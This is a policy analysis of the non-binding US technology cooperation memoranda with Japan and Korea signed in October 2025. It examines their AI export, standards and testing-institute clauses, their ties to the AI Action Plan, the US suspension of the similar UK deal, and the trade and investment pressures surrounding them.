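# The US–Japan and US–Korea Technology Prosperity Deals of October 2025

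## How the deals came about, July to October 2025

The Technology Prosperity Deals (TPDs) are memoranda in which the United States and one partner government set out how they plan to work together on artificial intelligence and other advanced technologies. The Trump administration signed the first with the United Kingdom in September 2025 and two more in October, during President Trump's trip to Asia. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), signed both Asian deals for the United States, as the White House announced in *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea*. He and Onoda Kimi, Japan's minister of state for science and technology policy, signed a Memorandum of Cooperation (the Japan memorandum) in Tokyo on 28 October. He and South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, signed a Memorandum of Understanding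 (the Korea memorandum) on 29 October in Gyeongju, where South Korea was hosting that week's Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meetings.

Both deals start with AI, then cover quantum technology, 6G, biotechnology supply chains, research security and space. Japan's also covers fusion energy. Neither deal is legally binding or commits any money, as McKenzie (2025) reported in *US Signs Tech Deals with Japan and South Korea*.

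### The AI Action Plan

On July 23, 2025, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, a strategy drafted by Kratsios's office that set out much of what the American side wanted. Most of the plan concerns domestic innovation and infrastructure, but one of its three parts covers international diplomacy and security. The policy database AGORA holds the full text as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025).

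America's AI Action Plan argues that countries that cannot get American AI will turn to America's rivals. It therefore calls for the United States to offer the full AI stack (hardware, models, software, applications and standards) to every country willing to join "America's AI alliance". According to Kharon, a risk-intelligence firm, Kratsios said at a Washington think tank a week later that it would be "a really, really big problem" if most countries ran on a stack that was not American, and perhaps an adversary's.

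This departed from the Biden administration's approach, which had relied heavily on restricting exports of advanced chips. In January 2025, that administration proposed worldwide rules on access to computing power, which drew a backlash from allies. Trump rescinded the rules. The think tank CNAS (2025) saw the plan's international section as a formal turn from restriction towards promoting American AI overseas.

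The plan still includes technology protection measures, meaning export controls and similar rules that keep sensitive technology from rivals. It calls on allies to follow American controls and not to "backfill", which means selling rivals what American firms no longer may. Against allies that backfill, it proposes secondary tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US export controls to certain goods that foreign firms make with American technology. A government that joined the alliance could therefore expect both access to American AI and pressure to copy American export rules. That pressure has a commercial cost for Japan and Korea, whose chip industries have long had customers in China.

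America's AI Action Plan complained that the United Nations, the G7, the OECD and similar bodies had too often backed burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct. It also accused Chinese companies of trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It called for the State and Commerce Departments to use America's position in diplomatic and standard-setting bodies to promote innovation and "counter authoritarian influence".

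Critics saw the plan as a sales drive, and six days after its launch the British institute Chatham House published *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025). Kratsios gave this criticism some support in a speech in Incheon, Korea, on 5 August. In *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting* (2025), he promised an American stack "packaged for each customer nation's convenience". He told the assembled governments that they could follow a European model of "fear and overregulation" or accept the American offer and "make a deal". But he also offered things a wary buyer would ask for: control over national data, technical customisation, and American models with open weights, which a government can download and run itself.

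### The export order

On the day the plan came out, Trump signed Executive Order 14320, which turned the idea of exporting the stack into a programme. In the order, the White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), he gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to set up an American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies apply to it together, as consortia, and each proposal must contain a full-stack package with these parts:

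- computer hardware such as chips and servers, together with data-centre storage, cloud services and networking
- data pipelines and labelling systems
- AI models and systems
- security and cybersecurity measures
- applications for particular uses, such as software engineering, education, health care, agriculture or transport

A consortium must also name its target countries or regions, outline who will build, own and operate the data centres, list the federal help it wants, and comply with US export controls. It must describe whether, and to what extent, the hardware is American-made, but it does not have to show that it is, which leaves room for suppliers in allied countries.

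Applicants must submit proposals within 90 days of the public call. The Secretary of Commerce then selects proposals in consultation with the State, Defense and Energy Departments and OSTP. These become "priority AI export packages" with priority access to federal finance: direct loans and loan guarantees, equity investment, co-financing, political risk insurance, technical assistance and feasibility studies. These tools already existed, and Trump created no new fund.

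The Secretary of State has a related job that affects foreign governments more directly. It includes helping partner countries develop "pro-innovation" regulation that suits American AI systems, and analysing foreign rules that may hinder American products.

The programme was far from finished when Kratsios flew to Tokyo. On 21 October, 90 days after the order, the Commerce Department was asking the public for comments on the programme by 28 November, according to the law firm Mintz (2025). *Don't Overthink "The AI Stack"*, in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, described a great deal of confusion inside and outside government about what "the stack" meant and how to carry out the order. Japan and Korea were agreeing to promote AI exports with the United States before it had settled how its own export programme would work.

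### CAISI and its partner institutes

The deals also involve government bodies that test AI systems. The US body began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, an office within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that national security had served as a cover for censorship and regulation.

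CAISI changed less than that language suggests. It stayed in the same agency and continued testing, as Nextgov reported in *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). Its new mission included voluntary agreements with AI developers, evaluations of "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and searches for backdoors in adversaries' AI systems. The larger change was to its international role. Lutnick told CAISI to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and to help secure US "dominance" of international AI standards.

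Japan and Korea had each founded an AI Safety Institute in 2024, and both kept the word "safety" in the name. The White House said the new deals would "refocus" CAISI's partnerships with them on metrology and standards. Metrology is the science of measurement, which here means finding ways to measure what AI systems can do and how reliable they are. This shift closely fits CAISI's new mission. But such work can serve safety testing as well as trade, so we can't tell from the word "refocus" alone how much safety research the institutes would give up.

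### The UK deal as the model

The American and British governments signed the first TPD on 18 September 2025 at Chequers, the British prime minister's country house. Their text, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal*, covers AI, civil nuclear power, quantum technology and "foundations" that include research security and 6G. On AI, the two governments intend to promote American and British exports of "the full stack of chips, data centers, and models", advance pro-innovation policy, and link CAISI with the UK AI Security Institute. The two bodies were to work on measurement and standards, study the most advanced models and exchange staff.

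The Japan memorandum is plainly based on this text. Both open with the same phrase about a "next Golden Age of Innovation", and their passages on exports, policy and the testing institutes correspond. McKenzie found the Korean deal very similar too.

The British text includes many specific projects, such as a joint taskforce on quantum benchmarking and a two-year target for reviewing reactor designs. It also provides for a ministerial working group within six months of the deal taking effect and a review every year, while the Japan memorandum has no such timetable. The British text leaves out one part of the Action Plan, the enforcement of export controls, whereas the White House listed stronger technology protection among the gains from both Asian deals.

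The US and Britain also explicitly tied their deal to trade, writing that it would take effect "alongside substantive progress" on their Economic Prosperity Deal, the tariff agreement they had announced in May. The Cabinet Office of Japan's *Memorandum of Cooperation Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* (2025) took effect on signature.

### Older science agreements and newer tariff talks

The United States already had science and technology agreements with both countries, concluded with Japan in 1988 and with Korea in 1992. The preamble of the new US–Japan memorandum mentions the 1988 agreement. In *Korea and U.S. Sign 'Technology Prosperity Deal (TPD)'*, Asia Business Daily presented the Korean deal as an extension of the 1992 agreement into AI, quantum technology and synthetic biology. The US and Korean governments planned to work out the details at a meeting of the existing Korea–US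 Joint Committee on Science and Technology in Washington in 2026.

Korea and the United States had renewed their older science agreement for ten years in 2023, but the Japanese one was running on an 18-month extension from July 2024 and was close to expiring. Cole Donovan, a former OSTP and State Department official, told McKenzie that the Japan memorandum seemed to signal an intention to extend that agreement. He also saw little new in the form of the deals, which reminded him of the non-binding statements on quantum cooperation that the first Trump administration and the Biden administration had signed. Meanwhile, the State Department had abolished the office that negotiated and oversaw science agreements.

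The tariff talks had far more political weight than the technology deals in the week they were signed. Japan and the United States had reached a trade agreement on 22 July and announced a memorandum on Japanese investment on 4 September. On 28 October, the day of the US–Japan technology deal, Trump and Prime Minister Takaichi Sanae signed a pledge to carry out the trade agreement, which the White House's *Implementation of the Agreement Toward a NEW GOLDEN AGE* (2025) calls "this GREAT DEAL". They also signed a framework on critical minerals, and the two governments concluded a memorandum on shipbuilding, as Jiji Press reported in *Japan, U.S. to Enhance Cooperation on Rare Earths, AI* (2025).

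Korea's position was less settled. It had agreed on the outline of a trade deal with the US in July, but the two countries didn't sign the memorandum on Korea's $350 billion investment pledge, made in exchange for lower US tariffs, until mid-November, according to The Korea Times' *S. Korea, US sign MOU on $350 bil. investment pledge* (2025). Bae therefore signed the technology deal before the main economic agreement with Washington was final.

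### What each government wanted

For the United States, the deals were a way to carry out the Action Plan one country at a time. In a Tokyo speech that McKenzie quoted, Kratsios said, "We reject global governance of AI innovation," and added that the administration sought bilateral agreements instead. Washington also had a narrower commercial aim in Korea, where the White House said it would work with officials to reduce burdens on technology companies and app platforms and to remove barriers to new ways of hosting data. The export order had given the Secretary of State a similar task.

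Japan's motives are harder to document because the best evidence comes from newspapers. Three days before the signing, the Yomiuri Shimbun and other Japanese outlets reported a draft covering seven fields and described its purpose as countering China, according to Asia Business Daily's *US, Japan to Sign Memorandum on Seven Fields Including AI*. The reports mentioned the spread of Chinese AI in emerging markets, which joint exports might limit, and the Nikkei cited worries about data protection and accuracy in Chinese systems. The reports also linked the planned semiconductor work to AI-powered weapons. The signed text does not name China, and the Cabinet Office of Japan text covers advanced semiconductors without giving them any military purpose. The press accounts are probably a fair guide to the thinking in Tokyo, but they are not official policy.

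Korea had a grievance to settle over its place on the US Department of Energy's list of "sensitive" countries, which also includes China, Russia and Iran. The department had added Korea to the list's lowest tier in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Korea's foreign minister told parliament in March that the government had learned of the listing through unofficial channels, after the press broke the news (Los Angeles Times, *Will South Korea's 'sensitive' country designation impair cooperation with the U.S.?*, 2025). American officials never fully explained the listing. Korean officials linked it to a security problem at an Energy Department laboratory. The department had earlier reported firing a contractor who tried to board a flight to Korea with proprietary reactor-design software. Nonproliferation experts pointed instead to the growing debate in Korea about acquiring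 nuclear weapons.

The listing took effect on 15 April, after a month of Korean lobbying failed to reverse it. Korean researchers faced stricter background checks and had to file papers at least 45 days before visiting certain Energy Department facilities, according to The Korea Times' *Korea fails to reverse US 'sensitive country' listing taking effect Tuesday* (2025). Korea had previously been on the list from the early 1980s until 1994, so a quick exit looked unlikely. The department said the designation did not prohibit scientific cooperation, but many Koreans feared it would hurt joint work on AI and quantum computing.

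The memorandum covered those same subjects, and Asia Business Daily reported in *Korea and U.S. to Jointly Foster AI, Quantum, Space, and Bio* (2025) that the agreement to expand basic research and exchanges of researchers appeared to have eased much of the concern. The memorandum could not lift the designation, because the Energy Department controls the list and OSTP signed the deal.

Ha Jung-woo, Korea's presidential secretary for AI, said that joint research and full-stack exports would help make Korea one of the world's top three AI powers, and he spoke of strengthening "technological sovereignty". He wanted Korea to sell AI technology rather than just buy an American package, and both Asian deals provide for coordinated exports. The Chinese premier, Li Qiang, was also courting Korea and Japan that week, and at a summit in Malaysia he urged them to do more on science and technology cooperation.

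## What the two memoranda say

The Japan memorandum is a five-page text in English, mostly a list of subjects on which the two governments "intend to collaborate". The first part has eight focus areas for AI, and the second, headed "Trusted Technology Leadership", covers the other fields. The Korea memorandum has much the same layout. *Trump Embraces Japan and Korea AI Tech Stacks and Investment Commitments*, a note by Heidlage and Ngiow for clients of the consultancy BowerGroupAsia, describes the two as "nearly identical in structure and scope", with the Japanese one modestly broader.

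The Korean text takes up three pages in the US government's compilation of presidential documents. Its catalogue entry, the Office of the Federal Register's *Joint Statement on a Memorandum of Understanding*, includes a note that the compilers had no original to check the content against.

The AI Action Plan does not appear by name in the Japan memorandum. McKenzie and Heidlage and Ngiow both described the Korean text, and neither mentioned a reference to the plan there. Kratsios made the connection in his Tokyo speech, noting that international diplomacy was one of the plan's pillars. The connection also shows in the wording, most clearly in the passage on exports.

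### Policy frameworks

The AI part of the Japan memorandum opens with five aims: pro-innovation policy frameworks, exports, enforcement of technology protection measures, industry standards and children's digital wellbeing. Hoodline's *U.S. and South Korea Sign Groundbreaking MOU* (2025), an AI-assisted news article, quotes the matching sentence for Korea from a White House statement. That sentence lists the same five aims in the same order, plus a sixth, developing AI-ready datasets. The drafters evidently worked from one template, so differences in wording probably reflect changes that someone requested.

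The Japan memorandum does not define "pro-innovation," but the term had a fairly clear meaning in Washington by October 2025. The Action Plan called for removing rules that slow AI down, and the export order extended that aim to partner countries. Japan could agree to this easily because its AI law of May 2025 carries no penalties. Korea had more at stake because its AI Basic Act, due to take effect in January 2026, puts duties on companies whose systems have a high impact on people's lives and allows fines. According to the Korean news site Bloomingbit, the two governments planned to coordinate their differing AI policies through a policy framework, but this does not settle which of them would have to change.

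Japan and the United States also intend to promote "mutual understanding" of each other's guidelines for developing and adopting AI, and to harmonise practices "as applicable" so that the two sets work together. This work had begun by 2024, when the US measurement agency and Japan's AI Safety Institute published side-by-side comparisons of the American risk management framework for AI and Japan's guidelines for businesses. A company that follows one set can use such a comparison to see how much of the other it already meets. Neither country's rules serve as the model, whereas the Action Plan describes allies joining an American-led alliance.

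The White House was more specific in its announcement on Korea, promising to ease burdens on technology companies "with particular attention to removing barriers to innovative data hosting architectures". Such a barrier might be a rule that certain data must stay on servers inside the country, or on machines that no other customer shares. Cloud companies dislike these rules because they make it harder to serve many countries from the same data centres.

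It is less clear how far Korea agreed to this. None of the six aims Hoodline quotes deals with company burdens or data hosting. McKenzie's account of the Korean text and the summary in Digital Watch's *Alliance science pact lifts US–Korea cooperation on AI, quantum, 6G, and space* also omit these subjects. The phrase about hosting architectures is unusually specific for a press release and may well come from the memorandum's list of focus areas. But the White House says the United States will do this with Korean counterparts, whereas it says the two nations agreed on the education programmes. The Japan memorandum has no such clause. The United States and Korea dealt with platform rules and cross-border data in a separate November document, the White House's *Joint Fact Sheet on President Donald J. Trump’s Meeting* (2025).

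### Exports across the full stack

In the Japan memorandum, the governments intend to promote exports of "infrastructure, hardware, models, software, applications, and related standards". This is the Action Plan's list of the parts of the stack, with infrastructure added at the front.

The plan was about American AI. The memorandum makes an important change by covering "Japanese and U.S." products at every layer of the stack. In the policy clause, the two governments likewise want to support the adoption of "a Japan and U.S.-led AI technology ecosystem".

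A joint stack makes some industrial sense, since hardly any country makes every layer alone. Japanese companies supply many of the materials and machines used in chipmaking, and Korean companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI processors need. An "American" data centre in a third country would probably contain parts from both. The harder cases are further up the stack, where the partners compete. The export clause gives no guidance on which product the two countries should back if a government in Southeast Asia is choosing between a Japanese language model and an American one. It also doesn't specify target countries, sources of finance or a minimum share for either side's companies.

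The Korean sentence refers to "trusted AI technology stacks" without specifying their nationality. In American technology policy, "trusted" usually means free of Chinese suppliers. The plural, if deliberate, leaves room for a Korean stack alongside an American one, which would suit Ha Jung-woo's hopes of selling Korean AI abroad. Bloomingbit describes the plan as a joint AI ecosystem in Asia and other countries that would support export cooperation in all areas of AI. If that is accurate, the Korean deal is more explicit than the Japanese one about where the exports should go.

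American officials put their own country first when they described the deals at home and abroad. The White House acknowledged that exports would be "coordinated" with each partner, but presented this as a way to "advance American interests", where the Japan memorandum uses the phrase "in a mutually beneficial manner". McKenzie reported that Kratsios said in Tokyo that the deal showed respect for Japan as a trusted partner, "including for the American AI ecosystem". The text Kratsios signed that day refers to a jointly led AI ecosystem. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Brings Home More Billion Dollar Deals* (2025) lists the Korean deal under a heading about "America's advantage", among steps to increase investment in American technology and access to it.

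The American summaries are consistent with the texts, since joint exports can also serve American interests, but they suggest that the partners may expect different things. Japan's memorandum gives it grounds to ask that Japanese products be included in the packages, and Korea's appears to do the same. Someone who read only the summaries might think both countries had mainly agreed to help sell American products.

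### Technology protection measures

The Japanese memorandum's wording on technology protection is more cautious than the Korean one's. The governments intend to ensure "the rigorous enforcement of existing protection measures" while "acknowledging the importance of strengthening" them. The focus area later in the memorandum is firmer, stating that they intend to strengthen the measures for critical and sensitive technologies and make the supply chain for the AI stack more resilient.

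The text does not specify whose measures these are. Because all cooperation is to stay within each country's legal framework, Japan can reasonably read the clause as stating an intention to enforce its own export controls, without promising to copy American ones.

In the Korean sentence, the governments intend to strengthen "the enforcement of technology protection measures". It drops the softer language about acknowledging importance, but it covers only enforcement, not the rules themselves. Digital Watch summarises the Korean commitment as enforcement of "compute protection". Compute is the processing power that AI needs, so this probably means controls on advanced chips, and the Action Plan includes a recommendation on enforcing those controls. The White House went further than the Korean sentence when it announced that the deal would strengthen both countries' "technology protections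 and enforcement".

The Japan memorandum is milder than the Action Plan. It does not mention China, backfilling, or the penalties the plan proposed for backfilling. Heidlage and Ngiow thought the two deals aligned Japanese and Korean industrial spending more closely with American strategic goals towards China. That may be their purpose, and the many references to "trusted" technology fit it. But the Japan memorandum has no clause on industrial spending, so the alignment would have to come from later decisions in Tokyo.

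The American position on export controls was also changing that week. Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, on 30 October, two days after Kratsios and Onoda signed a text on rigorous enforcement. Heidlage and Ngiow reported that the meeting produced an agreement to delay applying export restrictions on advanced chips to an expanded list of entities. This delay would make it harder for American officials to use the clause to press Japan or Korea for costly new controls.

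### The testing institutes

The White House's word "refocus" comes from the text itself. In the Japan memorandum, the governments intend to advance and refocus the partnership between CAISI and the Japan AI Safety Institute "towards a shared mission to promote AI innovation". The institutes are to do this by fostering a "secure and trustworthy AI ecosystem", and the clause lists three kinds of work:

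- best practices in metrology for AI
- the development of industry standards
- better understanding of advanced AI models and of applications in particular sectors, "to drive continued AI adoption"

Metrology is relevant to ordinary uses of AI. Suppose a company reports that its model answers 80% of a set of medical questions correctly. A hospital would want to know whether the questions resemble real cases, whether they appeared in the model's training data, and how much the score would change if the test were repeated. Metrologists look for sound ways to check these things, and industry standards turn their methods into procedures that companies in both Japan and the United States can follow.

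The clause contains nothing about risks or about testing or evaluating models. "Safety" appears only once in the Japan memorandum, in the name of the Japanese institute. Unlike the British deal, Japan's has no staff exchange, and it covers applications in particular sectors as well as advanced models.

The Action Plan called for better science for measuring AI systems and standards for fields such as health care, energy and agriculture, and the Japan memorandum closely matches both. But the plan also gave CAISI the job of evaluating the most capable models for national security risks, which the memorandum leaves out. The Trump administration's dislike of the word "safety" does not fully explain this omission, because the administration's own strategy kept this part of safety work.

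The clause still leaves room for safety research. An institute cannot tell a hospital or a bank how far to trust a model without studying how the model fails, and both "understanding advanced AI models" and "secure" are broad enough to include dangerous capabilities. The two institutes could test a model for hacking skills together, but the clause doesn't direct them to, and an official choosing between projects could more easily defend one that helps companies adopt AI. How much safety research continues after the refocusing therefore depends on the institutes' own priorities and budgets.

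For Korea, Digital Watch also reports joint work on metrology and standards by CAISI and the Korean institute, and lists "safety standards" among the deal's AI plans. Korea may have kept some safety language that Japan did not, though a two-word summary is weak evidence.

### Research, datasets and children

The first focus area in the Japan memorandum is research that applies AI to science, industry and society. The memorandum names the bodies expected to support this work: two Japanese research funders (the Japan Science and Technology Agency and the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science), the Japanese research institute RIKEN and the US National Science Foundation. The projects are to be "use-inspired", meaning that researchers start from a practical problem. A second focus area covers high-performance computing, leading-edge semiconductors and quantum computing as foundations for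 AI. The Action Plan also had recommendations on AI for science and on American chipmaking, but it treated both mainly as domestic investments, whereas the memorandum makes them subjects for joint work.

Only the Korean deal lists AI-ready datasets among its aims. Such data is cleaned, labelled and documented well enough for developers to train or test a model on it without months of preparation. The Action Plan also recommended that the United States build the world's largest and best scientific datasets of this kind. The Korean deal doesn't limit the data to science, and it leaves open who would hold the data and whether American companies could train on Korean records. Those questions would matter a lot in health care, for example, where privacy law limits what hospitals can share.

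In the memorandum with Japan, the governments intend to "safeguard" children's digital wellbeing, and in the one with Korea, they intend to "foster" it. The Japan memorandum combines this aim with preparing future generations for "the workplace of tomorrow" in a single focus area. The clause on children has no close match in the Action Plan, which discusses education mainly as preparation for work.

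Korea's deal also brought it into a programme of the First Lady, Melania Trump. The White House's *The Republic of Korea Joins First Lady Melania Trump’s Fostering the Future* (2025) called the agreement the first of its kind in her new coalition, which promotes technology and education for children. The Office of the Federal Register lists her among the subjects of the Korea memorandum, so the programme probably appears in the text as well as in the publicity. According to McKenzie, Korea and the United States pledged to "engage in discussions" on science and technology education.

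The Japan memorandum omits some large themes of the Action Plan, including its support for open-weight models and its call for AI systems free of what the administration considered ideological bias. The drafters seem to have kept the parts of the plan that a foreign government could easily share and left out the more domestic arguments.

### The other fields

The Japan memorandum covers each of the remaining fields in one paragraph. The table compares them with the Korean deal, as McKenzie, Digital Watch and the White House describe it.

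| Field | Japan memorandum | Korea memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Research security | Help for universities, institutes and companies in spotting threats to their research | Similar help, with joint analysis of threats |
| 6G | Open RAN and AI-RAN, optical networks, submarine cables | Interoperable supply chains and joint work on standards |
| Drug supply chains | Finding and fixing weak points, including at contract manufacturers | Resilient supply chains for drugs and biotechnology |
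| Quantum | Measuring the performance of quantum technology and developing algorithms | Interoperable standards and stronger links between institutions |
| Space | Artemis missions to the lunar surface, orbital debris | A small Korean satellite aboard Artemis II, a Korean positioning system compatible with GPS |
| Fusion | Research at the JT-60SA facility | Not among the fields covered |
| Basic research | No separate heading | Large joint projects and exchanges of researchers |

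The 6G passage is the most developed of these in the Japanese text. It covers Open RAN, a way of building mobile networks from different suppliers' parts so that an operator doesn't have to buy everything from one company, and AI-RAN, which adds AI to the radio network, for instance by running both on the same computers. The two governments intend to cooperate in standards bodies "to shape global telecommunications standards with the Participants' shared priorities". This is closer to the Action Plan's complaint about Chinese influence on standards than anything in the AI clauses, though it doesn't mention China either. The passage also assigns the work to particular agencies, including Japan's communications ministry and the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration.

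Fusion is the clearest addition in the US–Japan memorandum. The two governments want research at JT-60SA to help companies develop commercial reactors. JT-60SA, which Japan built with the European Union in Naka, north-east of Tokyo, is a tokamak, a machine that uses magnets to hold fuel hot enough for atomic nuclei to fuse. The governments also list work on magnets, materials and the fuel cycle.

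Heidlage and Ngiow note that Korea's deal explicitly mentions advanced manufacturing, which Japan's does not. Korea's space projects are also more specific. Besides the satellite on Artemis II, NASA's crewed flight around the Moon, McKenzie lists cooperation under a programme in which NASA pays private companies to carry equipment to the lunar surface.

The passage on basic research comes closest to a Korean request. In the text quoted by Hoodline, the US and Korean governments intend to expand participation in "large-scale projects" and to support exchanges "among researchers of both sides". Korean scientists had faced extra checks at US Energy Department laboratories for six months, and their government could present this passage to them as a result.

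## Whether the deals bind, and what pressure stands behind them

Neither deal is legally binding. In the Cabinet Office of Japan's text of the Japan memorandum, the section on legal character rules out binding rights and obligations under international law and either country's domestic law. It also commits neither government to spending money and leaves their existing agreements unchanged. Either government can end the memorandum by written notice. If they can't agree on an end date, it ends 180 days after the notice arrives.

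The Korea memorandum has similar terms. According to Hoodline's summary, the deal is not legally binding, took effect on the date of the last signature, and can be ended by mutual decision or written notice. The summary gives no notice period. Cooperation must follow national laws and international obligations, and the deal commits no funding, as McKenzie reported.

A Korean laboratory that planned a project around the deal could not demand American money for it. If American officials stopped coming to meetings, Japan could not bring a complaint before any court or tribunal.

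### The wording, and what Congress must see

The Japan memorandum uses the usual wording of a non-binding instrument, a signed text that states governments' intentions without creating legal duties. Governments choose such wording to show that they don't mean to be bound. The memorandum's "Participants" "intend to" collaborate once it "becomes operative", whereas a treaty typically says that "Parties" "shall" do things once it "enters into force". The exit clause likewise says that a government that leaves "should" give notice, rather than "shall".

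The title "memorandum" matters less, because governments sometimes put binding duties in documents with that name. The White House called the TPDs "bilateral agreements", but Cole Donovan, the former OSTP official, told McKenzie that they are not international agreements in the formal, legal sense. The Office of the Federal Register filed the Korean text among the president's joint statements.

Congress still has a right to see some texts of this kind. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 required the Secretary of State to send Congress all international agreements that had not gone to the Senate as treaties. In 2022 Congress extended the law to "qualifying non-binding instruments", as the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* explains. The Secretary must send the text of each one, with a detailed description of the legal authority for it.

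According to *Amendments to the Case-Zablocki Act Concerning Reporting and Publication of International Agreements*, an instrument can qualify either because officials could reasonably expect it to have a significant impact on US foreign policy, or because the chair or senior minority member of a congressional foreign affairs committee asks for it in writing. The implementing rules, in the eCFR's *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023), apply to all agencies that negotiate and conclude international agreements, so signing through OSTP instead of the State Department should not exempt the deals.

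Whether the deals meet the foreign-policy test is a matter of judgment. Kratsios presented them as the American alternative to global governance of AI, which makes it awkward to call them insignificant. A government lawyer could answer that texts that impose no duties and commit no money change little. A written request from one committee leader would get Congress the text and the legal reasoning whether or not the deals meet the test, but it would not make them binding.

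### The suspension of the British deal

The British deal is the best available evidence of what can give such a deal force, because the United States suspended it within three months of signing. Like the Japanese deal, it creates no legal obligations, commits no funds and has a 180-day exit. But it also has the trade condition, which ties its start to "substantive progress" on the Economic Prosperity Deal. The White House text doesn't define that phrase or name anyone to judge it. Washington could therefore hold back the technology deal without notice until it was satisfied on trade.

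The United States suspended its technology deal with Britain on 16 December 2025. Kratsios confirmed the suspension that day, according to Free Malaysia Today's *UK looks to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal* (2025), and cited Section III, which contains the trade condition, in a post on X. Reuters' *US pauses implementation of $40 billion technology deal with Britain* (2025) valued the deal at $40 billion, but the memorandum itself commits no money. The figure roughly matches the £31 billion of investment that Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and other companies announced alongside it.

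The American complaints were about regulation and trade, and had little to do with AI research or quantum computing. Reuters reported concern about Britain's digital regulation and food standards. ITPro's *UK’s ‘Tech Prosperity Deal' with US hits rocky ground* also cited trade barriers in cars, pharmaceuticals and steel, and Trump's reported dislike of the Online Safety Act, which requires technology companies to protect users from harmful content.

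Another grievance was Britain's Digital Services Tax, a 2% tax on what large companies earn from British users of search engines, social media and online marketplaces. In its *Fact Sheet* on the May 2025 trade deal, the US Trade Representative had called the tax "discriminatory, unjustified" and complained that Britain was unwilling to address it fully. By suspending the technology deal, Washington could reopen a point Britain had refused to concede in the trade talks. ITPro suggested that the halt might simply be a pressure tactic. The British government replied the next day that it wanted to resume talks promptly.

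The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that negotiators were meeting again. By late October the deal had only partly revived, and the tax and online safety issues were still unresolved, according to *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026). Companies had meanwhile abandoned some of the investment pledges.

Britain made its clearest move in August, under its new prime minister, Andy Burnham. After the Trump administration warned that its threat of 100% tariffs over digital taxes was "not a bluff", Britain signalled that it might reconsider its own tax, Ventura (2026) reported in *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*. Kirkwood cites a Politico report that Britain meant to replace the tax once a global solution existed, not to scrap it outright. The tariff threat apparently moved the British position,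 eight months after the suspension, and the technology deal looks like a minor source of leverage by comparison.

Britain had hoped to attract American investment while keeping its freedom to regulate. Fattahi (2025), in *US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal*, thought the suspension showed how fragile that strategy was when the country relied on American cloud companies for computing power. He also saw the suspension as a signal to other countries with digital taxes.

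Japan is better protected on paper. Its memorandum took effect on signature and has no trade condition, so American officials can't argue that it never started. But the deal doesn't oblige anyone to do anything, and Washington could cancel every meeting without notice. The British clause gave Kratsios a justification for stopping work, though he would have been free to stop it anyway.

### Korea's platform rules

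Korea's deal also took effect on signature, but Korea soon made separate promises on digital trade. In the joint fact sheet of November 2025, which the White House published, the two governments used the verb "commit" where the technology memoranda have "intend". The main digital commitments are:

- US companies will not face discrimination or "unnecessary barriers" in laws and policies on digital services, including network usage fees and online platform regulations
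- the two governments will make it easier to transfer data across borders, including location, reinsurance and personal data
- Korea will add procedural protections in competition cases, including recognition of attorney-client privilege

Each of these concerns an existing dispute. Korean internet providers want companies such as Netflix to pay network usage fees for the traffic they send. Location data includes detailed maps, whose export Korea has restricted on security grounds. Korean lawmakers have also proposed special rules for the largest online platforms, and American companies expect to bear much of the burden.

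The fact sheet did not end the argument over platform rules, because the two sides can read "discriminated against" differently. If Korea passed a law for all platforms above a certain size, Korean officials could point out that it covered the Korean company Naver as well as Google. American officials could reply that the threshold caught mostly American firms. American officials have already made much the same argument about the British tax, which applies only to companies with more than £500 million in global revenue and £25 million from British users.

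The two governments also promised that the joint committee of their free trade agreement would adopt a plan of action on trade barriers by the end of 2025. The Korea Economic Institute's *What the Updated U.S.-Korea Trade Terms Signal for Investors and Policymakers* describes the plan as a way to cement progress on the commitments. The plan gave American negotiators a forum and a date for pressing their complaints, and the technology memorandum is not known to provide either.

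The same document contains the tariff terms. The United States set a general rate of 15% for Korean goods, with existing duties counting towards it, and lowered its tariffs on Korean cars to 15%. On semiconductors, Korea's most valuable export, it promised only that any new tariff would be no worse than the terms in a future deal covering at least as much chip trade as Korea's. The United States decides which deals qualify. A Korean minister considering a platform law therefore also has to think about car and chip exports.

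Kirkwood recounts that Trump warned in a February 2025 memorandum that the United States would investigate taxes and regulations that discriminated against American firms and respond with tariffs. In January 2026, Trump threatened on social media to raise tariffs on Korean cars, lumber and pharmaceuticals from 15% to 25%. His stated complaint was that Korea's legislature had not enacted the trade deal, so the threat was not a penalty for platform rules. But it showed Seoul that he was willing to reopen tariff rates within months of settling them.

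### The investment pledges

Japan and Korea also used memoranda to promise investment in exchange for lower tariffs, but those memoranda were meant to produce money. Japan pledged up to $550 billion and Korea $350 billion, though Heidlage and Ngiow warned in October 2025 that the figures were "by no means final".

Korea pledged $150 billion for shipbuilding and $200 billion for other investments. The Korean translation of the memorandum, *대한민국 정부와 미합중국 정부 간의 전략적 투자에 관한 양해각서* (2025), sets out how the two governments will choose projects for the $200 billion. An investment committee recommends those it considers commercially reasonable, and the US president selects from them. Korea must commit the money by 19 January 2029, the day before Trump's term ends.

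Korean negotiators won some limits. Korea doesn't have to provide more than $20 billion in any calendar year, and it can ask to change the amount or timing if the payments threaten to destabilise its currency. Under that cap, the $200 billion would take at least ten years to pay, so Korea could make all its commitments on time and still be paying in the mid-2030s.

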